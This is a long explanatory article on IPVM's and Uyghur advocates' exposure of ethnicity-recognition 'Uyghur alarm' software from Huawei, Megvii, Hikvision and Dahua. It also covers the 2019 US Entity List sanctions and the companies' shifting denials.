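# IPVM and Uyghur advocates on ethnicity-recognition AI and China's "people-centred" AI diplomacy

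## Ethnicity recognition, the groups that exposed it and the US sanctions of 2019

Between 2018 and 2021 IPVM, a US research and news organisation covering video surveillance, published company documents, code, patents and police standards which showed that Chinese firms had built software to tell from a face whether a person is Uyghur. Uyghur organisations cite these findings when they ask governments to sanction the firms. The Chinese government denies that it violates Uyghurs' rights, and since October 2023 it has used its Global AI Governance Initiative to promote abroad a "people-centred" AI free of ethnic discrimination. The wider dispute about Xinjiang includes a narrower one over what the documents prove about the companies and their police customers.

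### The Uyghurs and Xinjiang

The Uyghurs are a mainly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. About 11 million of them live in China, most in Xinjiang, a north-western region that many Uyghur exiles call East Turkestan. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party chief in 2016 and had thousands of new police stations built. From April 2017 the authorities put Uyghurs and other Muslims into a network of internment camps. Estimates of the number detained vary. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) put it at more than 1.5 million, while Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, said over one million. Beijing at first denied that the camps existed, but in 2019 it began to describe them as boarding schools that teach job skills and discourage extremism. The United Nations concluded in August 2022 that China's actions in the region "may constitute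 international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

Electronic surveillance accompanied the detentions. Xinjiang's police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data from cameras, devices that log nearby phones and other sources, and flags people to officials as potential threats. Face recognition cameras are an important part of the system.

### How software sorts faces by ethnicity

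Face recognition matches a face to a known individual by turning an image into a string of numbers and looking for the closest match among stored faces. Ethnicity recognition sorts faces into groups, such as "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur", even if the software has no record of who the person is. A camera network can run both on the same picture. Chinese company documents use the terms "Uyghur alarm" and "Uyghur warning" for a feature that alerts the operator, usually the police, whenever the system classes a face as Uyghur. The label can also serve as a search filter. In a patent filed in July 2019, SenseTime, one of China's largest face recognition companies, gave the example of an operator searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard.

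Firms often sell ethnicity recognition as an extra feature of a face recognition product. Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, argued in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021) that developers have to build it deliberately. He wrote this expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. A developer has to train a separate classifier on images in which people have marked by hand which faces are Uyghur. Healy estimated that this takes thousands of Uyghur faces and, probably, thousands of hours of labour. The hours are a guess, and a developer who reuses parts of an existing face recognition model could likely manage with fewer. Even then, somebody has to choose "Uyghur" as a category, collect the faces and label them, so a product cannot end up with that category by accident.

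It is much less clear how well such classifiers work. IPVM reported in November 2019 that the Chinese government had asked for only 70% accuracy in a 2017 draft guideline. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised "no less than 90%" for one of its cameras. IPVM, which tests such products, expected serious errors because many vendors' software already has difficulty distinguishing men from women, and the facial differences between ethnic groups are subtler and harder to detect on street video.

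The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many Uyghurs pass the camera as well as on the system's accuracy, so even the better figure does not give that share. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, 100 of 100,000 passers-by are Uyghur, and the system is right 90% of the time for both Uyghurs and others. It raises 90 true alarms, but it also misclassifies a tenth of the other 99,900 people, which makes 9,990 false alarms, so under 1% of all alarms are correct. At 70% accuracy, the system would raise 70 true alarms and 29,970 false ones, and about one in 430 would be correct. But if half of the 100,000 were Uyghur, as could happen in a Xinjiang city, the 90% system would raise 45,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, and nine in ten would be correct.

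Operators have some room to adjust this because many classifiers give a confidence score. A programming guide from the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft, for example, contained a sample face that the software rated as Uyghur with 48.7% confidence. Police who act only on high scores get fewer false alarms and miss more Uyghurs. The main objection, however, is that the software brings Uyghurs to the attention of the police for being Uyghur. A more accurate system would do that more reliably, though it might spare some Han Chinese pedestrians an identity check.

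### The New York Times report of April 2019

Most people outside the industry first heard of the practice on 14 April 2019, when the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face-scanning systems to pick out Uyghurs and keep records of their movements. According to the summary in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*, police used the systems in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou and along the coast of Fujian province. Authorities in Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River, ran a system that checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions wanted the technology. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) quoted the reporter, Paul Mozur, as explaining that the police could then search the records of anyone the software had marked as Uyghur.

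The Sanmenxia figure counts scans, not people stopped or classed as Uyghur. It is still evidence of use, which is rarer in this field than evidence that a product exists. The cities are far from Xinjiang and Uyghurs are a small minority in them, so they resemble the first case in the arithmetic above, where nearly all alarms are false.

### IPVM and the Uyghur Human Rights Project

IPVM had been a niche trade site for most of its life. John Honovich founded it in 2008 after working unhappily at security-technology firms that he thought promised more than they delivered. He used his own money and refused to run advertisements because he thought advertisers had bought much of the trade press. IPVM doesn't take sponsorship or consulting fees from manufacturers either. In *The Tech Site That Took On China’s Surveillance State*, a profile for The Atlantic, McLaughlin (2022) described a staff of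 about 25, more than 15,000 subscribers, and a warehouse in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where technicians test and dismantle cameras.

IPVM's work on China draws largely on material that companies and public bodies have put online. Its staff search company websites for manuals, test reports and software development kits (SDKs), the code and instructions a company gives programmers who build on its products. They also read patents and tenders, the public calls for bids in which government buyers set out their requirements. Large newspapers have often published the results jointly with IPVM. Using companies' own documents makes the findings hard for those companies to dismiss as hostile propaganda. However, companies have deleted pages after IPVM asked about them, which leaves outsiders dependent on IPVM's copies.

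Critics question IPVM's independence. Anonymous bloggers call Honovich a bully who smears companies he dislikes. China Daily, a state-backed newspaper, called IPVM a "mass surveillance company", and Hikvision asked congressional ethics officials to investigate whether IPVM had broken lobbying disclosure rules. IPVM is not neutral, and Honovich says openly that he will not treat Xinjiang as a question with two sides. In 2021 Healy escorted a former Xinjiang detainee and his family from Kyrgyzstan to Turkey for fear that Kyrgyzstan would deport the man to China, although Healy told McLaughlin that he did not see IPVM as an advocacy organisation. IPVM's lack of neutrality is a reason for caution about its headlines, such as "Dahua Racist Uyghur Tracking Revealed", and its interpretation of ambiguous phrases, but it has little bearing on whether a manual downloaded from a company's website is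 genuine.

The Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), based in Washington, has always been an advocacy organisation. It researches the repression of Uyghurs and lobbies governments to act against it. It also bases demands on technical findings of the kind IPVM supplies. In 2019 the lawyer Nury Turkel was its chairman and Omer Kanat its director.

### The Entity List rule

One of those demands had been partly met before IPVM published most of the work it is now known for. Exporting US-controlled goods and technology to any organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added 28 Chinese organisations to the list in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), effective on 9 October 2019. Twenty were public bodies: the Xinjiang regional police authority, 18 police bureaus under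 it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua are the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu are face recognition firms, and iFlytek makes voice recognition software. Meiya Pico and Yixin work in digital forensics and data analysis.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on such additions by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is a low standard, and the committee does not have to prove a violation in court. The law also exempts the rules that make these additions from the usual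 public comment.

The Bureau wrote that the police bodies were engaging in such activities and that the companies were "enabling" them. It declared all 28 "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It published no separate findings on any company. It did not mention face recognition or ethnicity recognition in its reasons, which concerned only Xinjiang, not Hangzhou or Sanmenxia. The list of companies also does not match those linked to ethnicity recognition. It included iFlytek, a voice-technology company, and left out CloudWalk, which the New York Times had named as a developer of ethnicity-recognition software. The rule is therefore not an official US finding that Hikvision or Megvii built Uyghur-recognising software.

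According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), this was apparently the first time the Bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not themselves involve US-controlled items. It explained that no supplier, American or foreign, may send the 28 any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence from the Bureau. The Bureau presumes it will refuse licences for most items, but it judges a few categories case by case, including some goods that protect against chemical or biological agents.

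The listing does not stop anyone from buying the companies' products, and it freezes no assets. Press reports that it barred US firms from all trade with them were wrong on this point. In February 2021 a group of US senators demanded that Amazon explain a multimillion-dollar deal with Dahua, a purchase to which the Entity List was no obstacle. (Section 889 of a 2018 defence law restricts what federal agencies and their contractors may buy, but that is a separate measure.)

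The order of events is easy to get wrong because the most quoted IPVM documents are about the same companies. Most of the dates below come from Healy's list of IPVM's publications.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–November 2018 | IPVM reports on Hikvision's and Dahua's contracts in Xinjiang |
| April 2019 | The New York Times reports on ethnicity recognition; IPVM follows with an article on the companies |
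| May 2019 | The US puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| October 2019 | The US adds the 28 Xinjiang-related entities |
| November 2019 | IPVM reports on Hikvision's camera page and on police tenders |
| November 2020 | IPVM reports on Dahua's SDK |
| December 2020 | IPVM publishes the Huawei and Megvii test report |
| January–March 2021 | IPVM reports on patents, on Dahua's "Uyghur warnings" and on police standards |

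The committee therefore cannot have relied on the product findings, which date from November 2019 onwards. It may have read the contract reports of 2018, which were public, but the Bureau cited no sources. The Trump administration listed Huawei separately, in May 2019, on national security grounds, a year and a half before the report of its "Uyghur alarm" test became public.

### The replies, and the suspicion of a trade-war motive

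Beijing responded at once. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2019*, Geng called the accusations "made-up pretexts" for interfering in China's internal affairs. He said that Xinjiang had no human rights issue of the kind the US claimed, and that all 25 million people there supported its measures against terrorism and extremism. When a journalist asked whether China understood the worry abroad that technology was being used to repress Muslim minorities, Geng objected to the journalist's phrase "reeducation camps" and called the measures preventive, but did not discuss the technology.

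Hikvision said that it "strongly opposes" the decision and respects human rights. It said it had hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador, in January 2019 to advise it on the subject. Its European branch regretted being "caught up in what is a broader political and trade dispute" and asked that any such decision be supported by evidence. Neither statement mentions Xinjiang. In its own statement, SenseTime (2019) said that it was "deeply disappointed" and was developing an AI code of ethics. It also said that it obeyed the laws of every place where it worked, which is a weak defence when the local authorities are themselves the ones accused.

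Megvii gave the most specific response. Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, quoted its emailed statement that there were "no grounds" for the listing, that about 1% of its 2018 revenue had come from projects in Xinjiang, and that none had in the first half of 2019. This answers the Bureau's charge directly but only in part, since Megvii concedes that it did work in Xinjiang in 2018. It also doesn't address what Megvii's software could do for police elsewhere in China.

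Uyghur groups welcomed the listing. Turkel called it "long overdue", and the Uyghur Human Rights Project (2019) described the listing and visa bans on Chinese officials as the first concrete action by any government. It urged investment funds and research partners to drop the companies. It also explained that export controls might work because many of the surveillance systems depended on American chips.

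Others doubted the US government's motives. The announcement came days before trade talks, although the Commerce Department said the two were unrelated. The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) recorded a suspicion that the US wanted to hold back China's AI industry, and Fortune (2019) called a slowdown of that industry a "desirable effect" for the Trump administration and for American competitors. The US may well have had both this motive and its stated one, which would not make the accusation false. But outsiders could not check the accusation against the evidence, because the Bureau did not release what it had on each company.

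### What became of the listings

Fortune reported that many of the companies had been preparing for the sanctions before October 2019. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2021), a small change in the US restrictions let SenseTime sidestep them. Listings also covered only the organisations they named, not their subsidiaries. The US later added five Xinjiang-based subsidiaries of Hikvision, as Wang reported in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*, and confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide is a ground for listing. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close the subsidiary gap permanently with a rule covering any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Within two months it had suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 because of trade negotiations with China.

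Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared the accounts of Chinese firms before and after they were put on the list with those of similar firms that stayed off it, and found that listing causes significant declines in revenue, employment and assets. The effect on innovation is less settled, and Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in listed firms' research spending in data from 2015 to 2022. Both studies cover listed Chinese firms as a group and measure company finances, not police use of cameras. Hikvision still had revenue of about $10 billion in 2020, its first full year on the list.

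Hikvision was still listed on 28 April 2026, according to Base's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd*, a page compiled from official screening lists. The other seven companies very probably were too. Removal requires a unanimous committee vote, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted only one removal from the whole list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. There were no additions in those six months either. In June 2026, Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reported that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

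## The Huawei and Megvii "Uyghur alarm" test

On 8 December 2020, IPVM and the Washington Post reported that software from Megvii, which had been on the Entity List for fourteen months, included an alarm for Uyghur faces. Their evidence came from Huawei, the world's largest vendor of telecommunications equipment, which had run the software on its own machines and recorded that the alarm passed the test.

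### The test report of January 2018

The document, "Huawei Video Cloud Solution and Megvii Dynamic Face Recognition Interoperability Test Report", is dated 8 January 2018. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), it is marked as confidential and not to be distributed without permission. Huawei had nevertheless put it on its public European website, where IPVM found it through a Google search. The company deleted the file shortly after the reporters asked about it. Harwell and Dou (2020), in the Washington Post's *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police*, reported that both companies acknowledged the document as real.

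An interoperability test checks whether two companies' products work together. In this test, Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the face recognition software. The system ran on Tesla P4 processors from the American chipmaker Nvidia. IPVM could not tell whether Nvidia knew of this use. Neither Huawei nor Megvii was on the Entity List at the time, so the list did not restrict such a sale.

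Huawei verified dozens of what the report calls "basic functions of Megvii's facial recognition system". One is a "Uyghur alert", which the Post translated as "Uighur alarm", and it is marked "passed". A separate box lists ethnicity among the attributes that the software estimates for each face, and that passed too. A vendor might defend an ethnicity attribute as one more descriptive field next to age and sex, but an alarm for a single named group has no such general purpose. John Honovich, IPVM's founder, said in a CNBC story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police or other operators could review it and respond. The operator could also call up video from the ten seconds before and after the software identified a Uyghur, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based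 biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*.

A pass means that the function worked on Huawei's equipment. It does not measure how often the software correctly identified Uyghurs, and IPVM's account gives no error rate. Honovich doubted that such software was accurate even in perfect conditions. The test report shows that by January 2018 Megvii had a function whose specification named an ethnic group, and that Huawei had tested it and recorded a pass. IPVM pointed out that the report does not mention where anyone had deployed the software.

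Some critics made claims that a compatibility test alone can't support. Ben Sasse, a Republican senator, said Huawei was "working to send Uyghurs to torture camps", and IPVM concluded that the collaboration "further proves" that many large Chinese surveillance firms are "deeply implicated in Uyghur repression". IPVM also had other evidence for its view, including contracts and police tenders.

### Huawei's replies in December 2020

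On the day of publication, Huawei spokesman Glenn Schloss called the work "simply a test" and said the system had not been used in the real world. He also said Huawei supplied only general-purpose products, with no custom algorithms. The document partly supports the last claim, since the recognition software was Megvii's. But Huawei had checked that the alarm worked, and in a finished system its platform would have sent the alarm to the police.

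Huawei replied a second time on 10 December, after the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship contract with the company. Griezmann, who played for Barcelona and had been a Huawei ambassador since 2017, told more than 30 million Instagram followers that he had "strong suspicions" the company had helped develop a Uyghur alarm. In a statement printed in Goal's *Griezmann severs ties with Huawei*, Huawei called the document's language "completely unacceptable" and attributed it to Megvii. It said a subcontractor, who was not a Huawei employee, had approved the document, and that "this mistake was three years ago".

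The wording may well have been Megvii's, because the report presents the functions as Megvii's. The subcontractor claim is harder to assess. Harwell and Dou described the document as signed by Huawei representatives, which would fit Huawei's account if the subcontractor signed on its behalf, but Huawei would then still have let a contractor approve the test in its name. The complaint about language also does not address the function, which would have flagged the same people under a more neutral label.

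Two days later, the explanation that this was a single lapse became less convincing. In the Post's *Huawei worked on several surveillance systems promoted to identify ethnicity*, Dou and Harwell (2020) reported that Huawei had developed surveillance products with dozens of security contractors, and that marketing documents advertised some of these products as able to identify a person's ethnicity. BBC News' *Huawei* reported that four partners besides Megvii had such products. These advertising claims do not show that the products worked, but they suggest that ethnicity recognition was a selling point in more than one of Huawei's partnerships.

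In its third reply, printed in the same Post story, Huawei said of ethnicity-recognition systems that "we do not develop or sell" them, and added that it was investigating the issues. It sent IPVM a longer version on 15 December and promised to improve its internal management. This reply addressed development and sale, whereas the first had addressed use. It could be literally true of the Megvii test, in which another firm had built the classifier. It is harder to reconcile with the joint products, unless Huawei meant that only its partners developed and sold the ethnicity function.

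### Megvii and the Foreign Ministry

Megvii told IPVM that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and that its business was about people's safety and well-being. It would not discuss the document on the record. The test report contradicts the denial's central point, because software must label a face as Uyghur before it can raise an alarm for Uyghurs. The claim that the products were not customized might be accurate if Megvii meant that it had not added the function for a particular client, but in that case the alarm was part of the standard product, as the heading "basic functions" suggests.

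Megvii's assurances on ethics had another weakness. In the prospectus for its attempted 2019 stock market listing, the company named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French firm Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had declined the invitation and never joined.

In a fax to CNBC, China's Foreign Ministry called the report "purely slander". It said that police used face recognition lawfully in some public places to prevent crime, that the measures were "not targeting any particular ethnic groups", and that China went no further than countries in America and Europe. "Slander" is a weak answer to a document that both companies had accepted as real. A product test cannot settle the claim about targeting, which concerns what the police do. The New York Times's 2019 reporting on police in Hangzhou and Sanmenxia is better evidence against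 that claim.

The comparison with other countries is accurate for face recognition, which police forces in many of them use. But the practice at issue was an alarm for one ethnic group, and the ministry did not name any American or European force that had one. Clare Garvie, a specialist in police face recognition at Georgetown Law, told the Post that an ethnic-classification tool had "no positive application and plenty of negative applications".

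### The patent applications

In January 2021 IPVM and the BBC reported that both companies had also mentioned Uyghurs in patent applications. Huawei had filed its application in July 2018, six months after the test, jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* described it as a deep-learning method for recognising the features of pedestrians in street images. The method addresses the effect of posture, such as sitting or standing, on accuracy. The application lists gender, age and "race (Han, Uyghur)" as attributes that the system might identify.

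The patent application is weaker evidence than the test report. An applicant does not need a finished product to seek a patent, and the ethnic categories here are an example of what the method could do. Still, someone chose those two groups as the example. Huawei said that identifying race "was never part of the research-and-development project" and should not have been in the application. It planned to ask the Chinese patent office for permission to delete the reference. Deleting it would change little in practice, since a method for recognising attributes in general would presumably still work for ethnicity. In CNN's *China's Huawei backtracks after filing for patent to identify Uyghur faces*, Conor Healy of IPVM asked what possible reason a company could have to train a computer to detect race.

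Megvii's June 2019 application covers retrieving portraits from a database and correcting wrong labels. It lists five ethnic categories: Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. Healy noted a line saying the system can connect directly to face recognition the police have already built. He also found several other Megvii patents that mention ethnicity or minority detection without naming Uyghurs.

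Megvii called the wording "open to misunderstanding" and said it would withdraw the application. ProPrivacy's *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech* quotes its fuller explanation that the software re-labels images using attributes supplied by third parties, some of them incorrectly. That is possible, since a program could correct a wrong ethnic label by finding another photograph of the same person, without judging ethnicity from the face. But the result would still be a more accurate database of people sorted by ethnicity, and the application mentions the police as a possible user.

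Megvii went further and said that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell" ethnic-labelling products. The claim that it has not developed them conflicts with the 2018 test, in which both the Uyghur alarm and the ethnicity attribute passed. Megvii conceded that it had "lacked appropriate control" of its marketing, sales and operations materials. If it meant that these materials had advertised functions its software lacked, it would still have to explain how two of those functions passed Huawei's test.

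Rushan Abbas, executive director of the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, told Asher-Schapiro in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* that companies had developed these technologies so that the state could carry out "brutal oppression" efficiently. She rejected the idea that the wording was the problem. The patent applications do not prove that purpose, although Megvii's reference to police systems makes it harder to argue that the purpose was innocent.

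### Zwicky's resignation and Huawei's investigation

Tommy Zwicky, vice president of communications at Huawei Denmark, resigned in mid-December 2020. Huawei disputed that he was a senior executive, though the head of its Danish office had publicly welcomed his appointment six months earlier. His contract kept him from explaining why he left until February. In The Washington Post's *Huawei official speaks out on why he resigned* (2021), he said he pressed colleagues for answers in an internal chat room and received a statement full of "template nonanswers". He also recalled being told, "We will not admit we made a mistake". This is his account alone, and Huawei declined to comment on it.

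The day before that interview, Kenneth Fredriksen, Huawei's executive vice president for the Nordic region, had confirmed to the Danish newspaper Politiken that Huawei had tested and patented ethnicity-detection systems. He said the company had stopped such work, and admitted that the lack of controls over these projects had been a mistake. He also said Huawei had never intended to contribute to discrimination, and that he did not believe it was involved in human rights violations.

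Fredriksen's account is more candid than the December statements. The claim that "we do not develop" such systems might have been accurate if the work had already ended, but it omitted Huawei's part in that work. Huawei appears never to have published the findings of the investigation it announced, and this interview is the closest thing to a result.

### Whether anyone used the alarm

Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition package with a note that the two firms had completed an interoperability test. IPVM could not establish whether this was the January 2018 test. If it was, customers could have bought the combination that Huawei tested, but that would not show that anyone bought it or switched on the alarm.

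A year later, The Washington Post's *Documents link Huawei to China surveillance programs* (2021) drew on more than 100 presentations that Huawei had posted on a public website and removed in late 2020. One promotes "One Person One File", a face recognition system that Huawei developed with the Chinese start-up DeepGlint. According to the slides, police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, had used the system since 2017 and it had helped them catch a number of criminal suspects. Other presentations describe camera systems with Huawei equipment in more Xinjiang cities, on highways and in detention centres.

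The slides are evidence that the Xinjiang police used Huawei's technology during the years of mass detention. However, they do not mention Uyghurs, and none of the five products that the Post described in detail is Megvii's. DeepGlint is a possible link, because Biometric Update's *Huawei allegedly partnered on more biometric ethnicity tracking systems* had named it among Huawei's partners in the Post's earlier story about ethnicity recognition. Even so, the reports do not establish that the system in Urumqi could recognise ethnicity, and it is still as unclear as it was in 2020 whether anyone used the Huawei and Megvii alarm.

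The presentations undermine another of Huawei's defences. John Suffolk, its global cybersecurity chief, told a British parliamentary committee in 2019 that the Xinjiang work was not one of Huawei's projects and went through "a third party". Yet Huawei's logo is on every slide about Urumqi. The company said it had "no knowledge of the projects" in the Post's report, which is hard to believe, because each of the five presentations ends with a Huawei copyright notice. The Post could not confirm who had seen the slides, or when.

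Alykhan Velshi, a vice president at Huawei Canada, said in 2020 that the company does not know how customers use its technology. If so, it is unclear how Huawei could be certain that no customer had used the alarm. Huawei may have meant only that it never sold the exact combination it tested, which its sales records could show. IPVM asked how Huawei could be sure but published no answer. Huawei also declined to answer CNBC's further questions.

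## Hikvision, Dahua and the police standards

IPVM found ethnicity recognition in the documentation for Hikvision's and Dahua's own products, so neither company could argue, as Huawei could, that it had only tested another firm's software. Both companies also worked for the police in Xinjiang. Healy's *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, an IPVM white paper of May 2022, reports that Hikvision signed five contracts there in 2017, worth about $275 million, to build and operate surveillance systems, some of them for mosques and internment camps. Healy put Dahua's Xinjiang contracts at nearly $1 billion, including $686 million for one county.

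### Hikvision's minority function and the deleted camera page

At the 2018 AI Cloud World Summit, a Chinese trade event, Hikvision demonstrated software that labelled people as "ethnic minority" without specifying a group. IPVM, which reported on the demonstration that May, thinks Hikvision showed the function by accident.

The New York Times wrote in April 2019 that Hikvision had offered a minority recognition function but had begun phasing it out in 2018. Healy's white paper attributes this claim to the company, but IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* quotes the newspaper's sentence, which attributes the claim to an unnamed source. Hikvision had therefore not yet said anything on the record.

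In the same month, Hikvision's Chinese website began advertising an AI camera. Hikvision claimed that the camera could analyse a person's sex, skin colour and "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)", and detect glasses, masks, caps and beards, all with 90% accuracy. When IPVM asked about the page in November 2019, a month after the US put Hikvision on the Entity List, Hikvision deleted it and declined to comment. Google had first indexed the page in April, so it had been public for about seven months. That is hard to reconcile with a phase-out that began in 2018, unless Hikvision had reused an old description.

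IPVM concluded that the camera sorted people into only those two groups. The wording doesn't establish this, since "such as" introduces examples and the software may have recognised other groups. But of China's 55 officially recognised minorities, Hikvision chose as its example the one the authorities were detaining en masse, presumably because it expected buyers to be interested. At the time, IPVM could find no other camera from a Chinese manufacturer whose advertising named Uyghurs. It suspected that companies were censoring themselves, which is plausible, but the lack of such advertisements doesn't prove it.

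IPVM made the best-known image of the case as an illustration for its article. It labelled the image as its own, but a reporter for The Verge tweeted it as a Hikvision marketing image, and more than 1,000 people retweeted it. IPVM then removed the graphic and sent corrections to people who were spreading it. It also corrected its illustrations, which had originally shown a man from the Hui, a different Muslim minority. Neither mistake affects the product description, which IPVM quoted in Chinese and which Hikvision has not disowned.

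### Hikvision's claim that it had removed the function

Hikvision first addressed the matter directly in 2020, in a statement to the Danish newspaper Politiken that IPVM published that June. It said that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that it had removed the function "through a firmware update", which amounted to admitting that the function had existed. Hikvision did not say when it had issued the update or for which products, so outsiders could not check the claim. IPVM also pointed out that the description fits the "ethnic minority" label of 2018 better than the camera that named Uyghurs. If Hikvision meant only the 2018 function, it could still have been selling Uyghur recognition. The company declined to clarify.

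Healy also cites a product page that Hikvision first posted in 2020. The DeepinMind data server it describes had a field for "Whether it is a minority group", with the values unknown, yes and no. The field is evidence against a complete withdrawal, although Hikvision could have written the page from an older specification and left the field in by mistake.

Hikvision claimed again in July 2022 that it had stopped equipping its cameras to identify minorities. The latest of these documents is a $6 million surveillance contract that the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded that December. IPVM obtained the contract and reported on it in July 2023. According to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), the 85-page document specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in its "Standard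 Configuration". Hikvision did not reply to IPVM or The China Project. Nvidia, whose chips the system used, said it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products".

IPVM considered the contract proof that Hikvision was still selling the technology, but it falls somewhat short of that. The China Project amended its article to explain that the contract specified Hikvision equipment but the county had not awarded it to Hikvision itself. Officials or the winning contractor might have copied the specification from an outdated product sheet, and nobody has shown what software ran on the equipment that Chengmai received. Charles Rollet, who reported the story for IPVM, was more cautious, telling The China Project that the contract "raises concerns" about whether Hikvision had ever phased the function out. The words "Standard Configuration" are still awkward for the company because they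 suggest that Uyghur detection came with the product rather than at the county's special request.

### The Prosper review

Hikvision has usually answered questions about Xinjiang by citing its adviser Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. His team reviewed the five Xinjiang contracts, and Hikvision published one sentence of the result. In it, Prosper did not find that the company had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses" or had acted in "willful disregard". The finding concerns the company's state of mind and leaves open whether its systems contributed to abuses. It also covers only the five projects, not the camera Hikvision had advertised on its website.

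More of the review became known in April 2023 through a recording, obtained by IPVM, of a talk Prosper had given the month before to Hikvision's Australian business partners near Sydney. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), Prosper said his team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them "line by line". He found the contract for Moyu County the most worrying because its language "identified Uyghurs" and called for surveillance of religious facilities. He recalled telling Hikvision, "This is a problem", and "We're not going to absolve the company". But he said his team did not think Hikvision was responsible, only that it had missed warning signs.

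The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) quotes a passage of the Moyu contract that supports his concern. The passage says of the county's people that "Uyghurs account for about 97%, and most of them believe in Islam", and calls the "enemy social situation" there relatively complicated. A company that signed this could hardly have thought the system was only for fighting ordinary crime.

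Prosper's defence of Hikvision is weaker than his criticism. He said that the company had built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government would use them, but he offered no documents to support this, and the contracts committed Hikvision to operating the systems for 11 to 21 years. In 2021, Hikvision told Fraser Sampson, then the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, that it did not control its devices after passing them to installers. Sampson objected that the projects were "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement". The ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund also relied on Hikvision's role in operating the systems when it recommended selling the fund's shares in the company.

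Prosper also said that Chinese companies had a "blind spot" because they had heard about terrorism in Xinjiang but not about foreign complaints of abuse. That may have been true of Hikvision when it signed the contracts in 2017, but it can't have been true for long. In the 2019 report announcing the review, the company wrote that it had read "numerous reports" linking surveillance products to human rights violations.

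Hikvision told Axios that Prosper's talk was one of its training measures and that it was "fully aware of the room for further improvement". It did not dispute the recording. The company accepted, in a meeting with Scotland's biometrics commissioner, that some people might reject the findings because it had paid for the research, but pointed to Prosper's reputation. It could have answered much of this objection by publishing the review.

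Police files from Xinjiang give better evidence of how officers used Hikvision's cameras there, and the cases involve a technology other than ethnicity recognition. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) described a 2018 case from Shufu County, in which a Hikvision camera filmed the number plate of a Uyghur man's car. The system matched the plate to his identity number and automatically sent the nearest police station an alert for his "immediate arrest". Police had flagged him because of links abroad. Police with such detailed records don't need software to guess from a face who is Uyghur. Ethnicity recognition would be more useful where they know less about the Uyghurs passing through.

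### Dahua's software development kit

In November 2020 Serge Bazanski, a software security engineer in Munich, found a reference to Uyghurs in Dahua's software development kit. The kit listed labels for the attributes of a person on video, including the ethnicity label "EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR". Borak reported in *Chinese surveillance giant expanding in the US attracts scrutiny* that no other ethnicity appeared by name. A separate list sorted people by race as yellow, black or white.

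Such a label indicates that a Dahua device may report a face as Uyghur, but it does not contain the software that makes the judgement. The code could therefore have been written in preparation for a function that no device yet had. Bazanski thought this unlikely. He told Borak that developers "set them in stone" when they write such kits and do not add things "accidentally or just in case".

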